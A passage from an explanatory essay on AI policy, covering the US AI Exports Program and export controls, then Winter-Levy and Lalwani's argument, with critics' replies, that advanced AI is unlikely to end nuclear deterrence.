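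They also proposed that American companies should think very hard before releasing the weights of their best models, but that whenever a Chinese company publishes an open model, an American one should immediately publish one at least as good. By Raschka's figures, American companies weren't doing this in December 2026, when Ergo was about three months behind Kimi.

*America's AI Exports Program*, a March 2026 report from the Institute for Progress (IFP), gives more detailed advice. Winter-Levy worked on it with Tim Fist, the think tank's director of emerging technology policy. The report's main recommendation is to sell cloud services, with American companies continuing to run the chips. A cloud company can often serve a new country from an existing data center, whereas building a new one can take years. Customers pay every month, and a Chinese company can't easily put its own software on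 the American hardware. The American operator can also check who its customers are and cut them off if necessary.

Many buyers will dislike that last feature. IFP proposes putting data centers inside the buyer's country, where local law applies, and offering confidential computing, in which the hardware protects data even while a chip is processing it. Only 33 countries had any public cloud computing for AI in mid-2025, so a local data center would be an improvement for most of the world. Confidential computing costs extra, and CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that the price could be too high for some markets. It suggests that federal financing cover part of the extra cost for sensitive work in areas such as health and defense.

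These measures protect buyers against foreign spying much better than against foreign shutdowns. A hospital using confidential computing could keep its patients' records from the American operator and still lose the service overnight. After June 2026, buyers have more reason to worry about shutdowns.

IFP also wants packages of different sizes. Microsoft and G42 announced a one-gigawatt data center in Kenya in May 2024, but by September 2025 construction had reportedly not begun, partly because there weren't enough customers. Smaller buyers might prefer an "AI in a box", a set of chips and software that can run without an outside connection. This would also come closer to giving them AI they could keep. Huawei and the Chinese company iFlytek advertise a 16-chip version in nearly 70 countries. The threat is small so far. Selling one box in each of 70 countries would take only 1,120 chips,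 and IFP couldn't tell whether the companies had sold any boxes abroad.

Finally, IFP proposes giving buyers tools to test American models for themselves. A health ministry could check whether a model resists attempts to get around its safeguards, whether it follows local law and how it compares with a Chinese model. With confidential computing, the ministry could test a closed model on its own premises without seeing the weights. Testing would address doubts about the model itself, but buyers would still have reason to worry that the US government could withdraw it.

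### The American AI Exports Program

President Trump ordered the program in July 2025. IFP's report began as a response to the Commerce Department's request for advice on it. The government helps American companies sell AI abroad through loans and guarantees, faster export licenses and diplomatic support. In February 2026 the White House added a fund at the World Bank and a corps of technical volunteers to help foreign governments use AI applications (*U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

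The money is modest for an industry this size. IFP counts about $305 billion in authorized funding at the two main lenders over six years. That total also has to cover projects unrelated to AI. IFP expected the largest American cloud companies to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026 alone. So the program can't steer the whole industry, but a loan guarantee or political risk insurance might decide a particular deal.

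The Commerce Department invited proposals on April 1, 2026, more than five months after the original deadline. It asked for "pre-set" consortia, groups of companies ready to offer everything from chips to applications. Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026) lists data center storage, which IFP had wanted to make optional, among the parts of a package. Buyers may choose individual parts. The department postponed a separate track for "on-demand" consortia, which would form to meet a particular foreign customer's needs.

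In May, Winter-Levy and Teddy Tawil, a visiting researcher at Carnegie, criticized the plan in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, published by Just Security. They supported its aim but objected that the department had named no target countries. It had promised to judge proposals by the "national interest" without defining the term, and had explained its four selection criteria in fewer than 70 words. Companies would therefore choose the markets, although the program was supposed to direct exports to strategically important countries.

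The article's main test is whether federal support changes the outcome. The first project marketed under the program was a data center in South Korea, a close ally where American companies already had customers. IFP had instead recommended large swing states where Chinese technology has a strong presence, such as Brazil and Indonesia. It left out India, which Lu and Winter-Levy had included, because China isn't a major competitor there and American companies were already investing heavily.

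*Just Security* acknowledges a problem with choosing harder markets. A deal may need government help because there are too few paying customers, as in Kenya. Winter-Levy and Tawil would ask each company to name the obstacle blocking its sale and explain how the government could remove it. They prefer the on-demand track because it starts with a buyer. When Washington takes the lead, they would have officials write down what a foreign customer wants, collect American bids and let the customer choose.

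The program's publicity has also been inconsistent. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, promised "a trusted, sovereign AI stack" in a Department of Commerce press release and then spoke of cementing America's position as the "indispensable engine" of AI. A government worried about dependence will notice the second phrase. IFP had advised officials to drop such language abroad and let companies talk about products and prices.

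Commerce accepted the first round of proposals until June 30. According to the timetable in the America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*, it had 60 days to decide on each one, so the last decisions were due by August 29. On August 27, the Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) found that the government had made progress in carrying out most recommendations in the AI Action Plan, the wider strategy that includes the program. Winter-Levy and Tawil had proposed judging the program itself by stricter measures, including how soon data centers open, how much of their capacity customers use and how many customers renew their contracts.

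Since then, the November 2026 export control rule has made some of the most important markets harder to enter. It requires licenses for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia and Thailand, all of which IFP had suggested as early partners. IFP had foreseen that new controls might disrupt the program and wanted security conditions in every large package from the start. The rule makes an exception for American companies operating in those countries, which favors cloud services, as IFP recommends, over chip sales to local owners.

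### Should Washington bargain over access?

*The AI Divide* advises Washington to make siding with the United States attractive by "forgoing aggressive attempts to leverage AI access". This advice is consistent with Winter-Levy's earlier work. He described a strategy of leverage in 2024 but never endorsed it, and even then he warned against asking for too much.

Winter-Levy still supports conditions on AI exports, and has consistently held that Washington may set terms about technology but shouldn't use AI to win unrelated disputes. Lu and Winter-Levy wanted buyers to enforce export controls and secure their data centers. Local companies receiving many chips would have to remove Chinese networking equipment and cut financial ties with American adversaries. They advised against demanding sweeping trade concessions or a full break with the Chinese economy. Winter-Levy and Leicht praise Pax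 Silica, an American initiative that trades access to technology for allied help with the chip supply chain. They criticize the use of a technology deal to change British food standards.

Buyers may not find that line as clear as he does. For a government that relies on Chinese investment, removing Huawei equipment is a foreign policy decision as well as a technical one. The United States could also threaten to withhold future licenses from any other country that buys American chips, as Winter-Levy and Phillips-Robins favored doing to enforce the Gulf deals.

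Winter-Levy and Leicht propose trade deals that commit both sides to lasting access, backed by mutual dependence. Such deals could work for the Netherlands or Japan, because Washington needs their chipmaking machines. Kenya and Nigeria have much less to withhold, so they would have to trust American promises, and they have good reason to keep a Chinese model in reserve.

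## Could AI let one nuclear power dominate another?

A middle power that depends on American AI has few ways to resist American pressure, but Russia and China have nuclear weapons. In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House director for technology and national security, ask whether AI could make those weapons useless as protection. They are responding to technologists such as Dan Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt, who have written that advanced AI could give one state complete control over its rivals. The Bulgarian news site Fakti republished the essay in translation as *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (Winter-Levy and Lalwani, 2025). Winter-Levy and Lalwani discussed the argument at length in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, recorded in November 2025 and published in March 2026 as *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani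 on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*.

Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to act by making the consequences look too severe or success look too unlikely. Between nuclear powers, it depends on second-strike capability, a state's ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating nuclear attack of its own. If both sides have this capability, neither can strike first without being devastated in return.

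Winter-Levy and Lalwani claim that AI can't give a state full dominance over a nuclear-armed rival as long as that rival can still retaliate. The US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet Washington struggles to get its way with Moscow. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that contests between nuclear powers depend more on a "balance of nerves" than on the balance of power. The side that cares more about the outcome will accept a higher risk of nuclear war, and a state cares most about its territory and the survival of its government.

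A leader in AI could still do a great deal. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that the American nuclear arsenal didn't stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion didn't threaten the existence of the United States. They expect that the loser of the AI race could still defend its territory but would lose most proxy wars.

### Finding and destroying every weapon

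A splendid first strike is a surprise attack that destroys all of an adversary's nuclear weapons. Missile silos stay in one place, so the hard part is destroying the weapons that move. Britain keeps all of its nuclear weapons on submarines. Russia and China carry missiles on large trucks as well as submarines.

Radar barely works through seawater, so navies hunt submarines mostly by sound. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI might detect a submarine by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites, and it could steer underwater drones. But most of these drones can't stay out for long, and the attacker would have to place many sensors in waters that the other side patrols. The defender could jam the sensors, play recordings of submarines to create false targets or keep its fleet close to home. One submarine can carry as many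 as 200 warheads, so missing a single submarine could ruin the attack.

Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow gaps between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom to reach the open Atlantic. Winter-Levy says this never came close to allowing a splendid first strike. But the episode does show that a major power can be slow to notice or fix a weakness in its most important weapons.

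AI is better suited to finding mobile launchers. American satellites and aircraft probably collect more images than analysts can examine, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, which gives anyone pictures to train a model on. Even a rough location would help an attacker with limited warheads, because it would probably bombard the whole area where a launcher might be. The defender can hang nets over roads, build decoys, send fewer radio signals and move its launchers faster. In a crisis it could also attack the satellites.

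Most of these countermeasures are cheap and need no advanced AI. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, thinks AI may help the hiders more than the seekers. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarizes his view that AI could be a "fog of war machine" that preserves deterrence by improving deception.

### Disabling command and communications

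An attacker could instead try to stop the order to retaliate. Nuclear command systems detect an attack, inform the country's leaders and carry their orders to the forces. The American one is made up of more than 150 separate systems. AI might make it easier to track mobile command posts or hit early-warning satellites. But it would do little against the command bunkers that China, Russia and the United States have built at least 700 meters underground, since they could survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon.

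Winter-Levy calls cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten command systems, and the hardest to assess. An attack might only need to delay those systems long enough for the attacker to destroy the submarines and launchers. He thinks exploitable flaws almost certainly exist, but sees several obstacles. Governments protect these networks better than almost any others. The networks run on different kinds of software, and some use no digital technology at all. An intruder would probably need to stay inside for a long time, and a defender who discovered the intruder might think a nuclear attack had begun. The attacker also can't test its malware on the real network, and any simulation would be limited by what the attacker knows about a secret system.

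Cutting off a country's leadership might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort", in which the prime minister may have told the commander to retaliate if the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union designed a system called Perimeter for the same situation. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, most accounts suggest it would have passed launch authority to local commanders if the General Staff stopped responding, though experts disagree about whether the Soviets ever fully deployed it.

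AI became much better at finding software flaws after the interview. In *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026), Krebs on Security reported that Microsoft had fixed more flaws that month than in any full year before, and credited language models for the volume. This makes it more likely that an AI with a command network's code could find a way in. But a government can search its own code first, while a foreign attacker has to steal a copy.

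But finding a flaw doesn't fix it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) cites a count of 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Military networks may take even longer to repair, and states are replacing old analog equipment with digital systems that give attackers more targets.

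So cyberattacks look more promising than they did in 2025, mainly as a way to confuse or delay, though testing and detection remain obstacles. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that the United States has acknowledged using cyber capabilities in its operations against Iran in 2025 and Venezuela in 2026. Neither country could have retaliated with a nuclear weapon.

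### Stopping the missiles

A defense against a large attack would have to detect the launches, follow hundreds of missiles moving at 20 times the speed of sound and destroy them in less than half an hour. AI could help tell real warheads from decoys, predict where missiles are going and design lighter interceptors. But a model needs good data on both warheads and decoys to learn the difference, and rivals can hide that data or distort it in their missile tests.

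Cost also favors the attacker, because an extra decoy often costs much less than an extra interceptor. Winter-Levy cites a possible American system that would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. A state that faced a perfect missile shield could still smuggle a bomb into a port or use a weapon like Poseidon, the nuclear-armed torpedo Russia is developing.

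### How reliable would a first strike have to be?

A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates why Winter-Levy and Lalwani stress certainty. Suppose a country has 300 nuclear weapons, a modest number beside China's total, which the Pentagon puts in the low 600s, according to the Arms Control Association. Suppose also that an attacker has the same chance of destroying each weapon, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 300 is then that probability raised to the 300th power.

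| Chance of destroying each weapon | Chance of destroying all 300 | Average number of survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | About 1 in 5 million | 15 |
| 0.99 | 5 percent | 3 |
| 0.999 | 74 percent | 0.3 |
| 0.99983 | 95 percent | 0.05 |

An attacker that misses one weapon in a hundred will almost certainly face retaliation. To have a 95 percent chance of destroying every weapon, it can miss only about one in 6,000.

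Real failures would be correlated. One decoy design might fool the attacker everywhere, and missing one submarine would leave all its missiles intact. If the average chance of destroying each weapon stays at 99 percent but failures come in clusters, a perfect strike becomes more likely, but a failed one leaves many more weapons intact. In the extreme case, where all the weapons survive or none do, the attacker has a 99 percent chance of complete success and a 1 percent chance of facing all 300.

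Clustered failures are hard to estimate in advance, even if they seem to favor the attacker. If there is a 10 percent chance that the defender has a secret countermeasure that would save even one weapon, the chance of a perfect strike can't exceed 90 percent, however good the sensors are. The attacker can't rehearse against the real arsenal to find out whether such a countermeasure exists.

### Would a nearly perfect strike be enough?

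American policy has long aimed at damage limitation, which means threatening an adversary's nuclear forces to reduce the harm they could do. Supporters see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. They also think an adversary will take American threats more seriously if it believes the United States could limit its own losses. Most academic specialists disagree. They think even 10 percent of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would do so much harm that "winning" the exchange would mean little, and that threatening the rest is dangerous.

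Winter-Levy describes both views without fully endorsing either. He says what counts as unacceptable damage is a political question that depends on the leaders and the stakes. In its summary of the interview, 80,000 Hours attributes a firmer position to the two authors, that most leaders wouldn't attempt a first strike without complete certainty.

The damage-limitation view matters more when an attacker combines the methods. The United States has 44 interceptors that each hit about 55 percent of the time, according to Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation. They would be nearly useless against 300 missiles. Against three single warheads without decoys, four interceptors per warhead would have about an 88 percent chance of stopping all three, if each interceptor's success were independent. So a first strike that destroyed only 99 percent of the missiles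 could tempt a leader who trusted the defenses. That leader would need considerable trust in them, because a missile can carry several warheads as well as decoys, and the surviving weapons might arrive by another route.

### Could a rival keep up?

Most of the countermeasures take time, so the argument depends on whether rivals can adapt as fast as AI progress produces military advantages. If they can't, Winter-Levy sees a dangerous period. He worries most about better processing of intelligence that a state already collects, because rivals may not notice the improvement, whereas they would almost certainly notice thousands of new interceptors or sensors spread across an ocean.

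The authors give two main reasons why a sudden leap in AI might still not let one nuclear power dominate another. The physical problems would remain, and armed forces would need time to test the new systems and rewrite their plans. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because the defender has a bureaucracy too, and slow institutions protect the defender only if the attacker's are at least as slow. Lalwani concedes that very fast progress "could really change the calculus", and this concession matters more given METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed.

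Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a rival wouldn't keep up. He agrees that deterrence has survived because defeating a nuclear arsenal costs far more than protecting one, but he rejects the premise that this will stay true when one side has much better AI. By the mid-2030s, he argues, AI could do most of the engineering and paperwork behind satellites, interceptors and missiles, cutting their cost to about a tenth. The leader could then build defenses and surveillance systems faster than the other side could build weapons and decoys.

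His own figures don't quite support that. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, so cutting the interceptor's cost to a tenth would only make the two equal. To give the defense a clear advantage, he assumes a $100,000 interceptor, a hundredfold cut. He also looks at the accounts of two rocket companies, where research and overhead make up about half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from production and parts. He expects parts to get cheaper because much of their price also covers engineering.

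Pimpale is more persuasive about timing. In a longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, he considers a surprise attack in peacetime, when Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons and most of their submarines in port. The attacker would then have to find only a handful of submarines at sea. Nets and decoys on remote roads wouldn't protect launchers still in their garrisons. The defender could keep more of its forces on patrol, which needs no advanced technology but costs money and makes accidents more likely.

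Pimpale estimates that a country would need two to five years to turn a sufficient AI lead into a first-strike capability. He thinks the leader could use that time to answer each countermeasure faster than the defender could devise the next. But he acknowledges that even with AI, research can't go faster than people can run experiments, and that defenders can build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly. His argument therefore shows that a large and lasting lead would be dangerous, but not that the defender would lose.

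James Fearon, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), agrees with Winter-Levy and Lalwani. He doubts that even AI as capable as people at most tasks would allow a reliable first strike on a well-prepared nuclear power, because the attack would be very complex and impossible to test.

### Getting around nuclear weapons

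Winter-Levy doubts that a state with far better AI could use economic pressure, propaganda or cyberattacks to get its way against a nuclear rival without having to defeat the rival's arsenal. He points out that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output, but have had little success in making it do anything it strongly opposes. He adds that sanctions and cyber operations have a very mixed record against nuclear powers.

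The example is good evidence about demands that threaten a government's survival, but it is less useful for predicting what would happen to a large trading economy such as China's, which has more to lose from economic isolation. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) modeled two economies competing in AI and found conditions under which even a modest early lead grows until the follower can't catch up. This can happen without self-improving AI, through much the same cycle of use and investment that Winter-Levy and Leicht describe in *The AI Divide*. Sytsma assumes that AI can fully replace human labor, and in many of the simulations the follower catches up.

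If the gap did keep growing, the weaker state could still deter an invasion. It would have more trouble preventing a long series of smaller losses, such as allies changing sides or export markets disappearing, because no single one would be worth a nuclear war. This objection doesn't refute Winter-Levy and Lalwani's claim, since they deny only that AI would bring complete dominance.

### The dangers if deterrence holds

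Winter-Levy and Lalwani don't find their own conclusion very comforting. A state that fears for its second-strike capability may build more warheads, make its launchers drive faster and let lower-ranking officers decide when to fire, so that retaliation doesn't depend on communications an enemy could intercept or cut. It may also remove steps between a warning and a launch. Each measure makes retaliation more certain but also raises the risk of an accident. Winter-Levy and Lalwani worry especially about countries with less money and less experience managing nuclear weapons, such as India and Pakistan.

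Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume edited by RAND and Perry World House, argues that a state might attack because it believes a rival is about to gain a first-strike capability, even if the rival never could. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that today's systems are already dangerous because they can speed up a crisis and give leaders more information than they can process.

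Governments have so far concentrated on keeping the launch decision away from machines. President Biden and President Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls this principle necessary but insufficient, partly because nobody has agreed on what it requires. The principle also does little about the delegation that Winter-Levy and Lalwani fear, because a lieutenant with permission to launch still counts as a human in control.

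They advise governments to bring AI specialists into nuclear policy and to check nuclear systems for flaws that advanced AI could exploit. They also advise officials to be careful about calling AI a race or a wonder weapon, since rivals may respond by building more nuclear weapons. They recommend that governments keep talking to their adversaries and pursue arms control.

Arms control has since become harder. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. The United States is also expanding its missile defenses through its Golden Dome program, which gives Russia and China a reason to add warheads whether or not the defenses work. A government can inspect its own command networks without anyone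 else's agreement, and the flaws that AI found in 2026 are a good reason to do that first.
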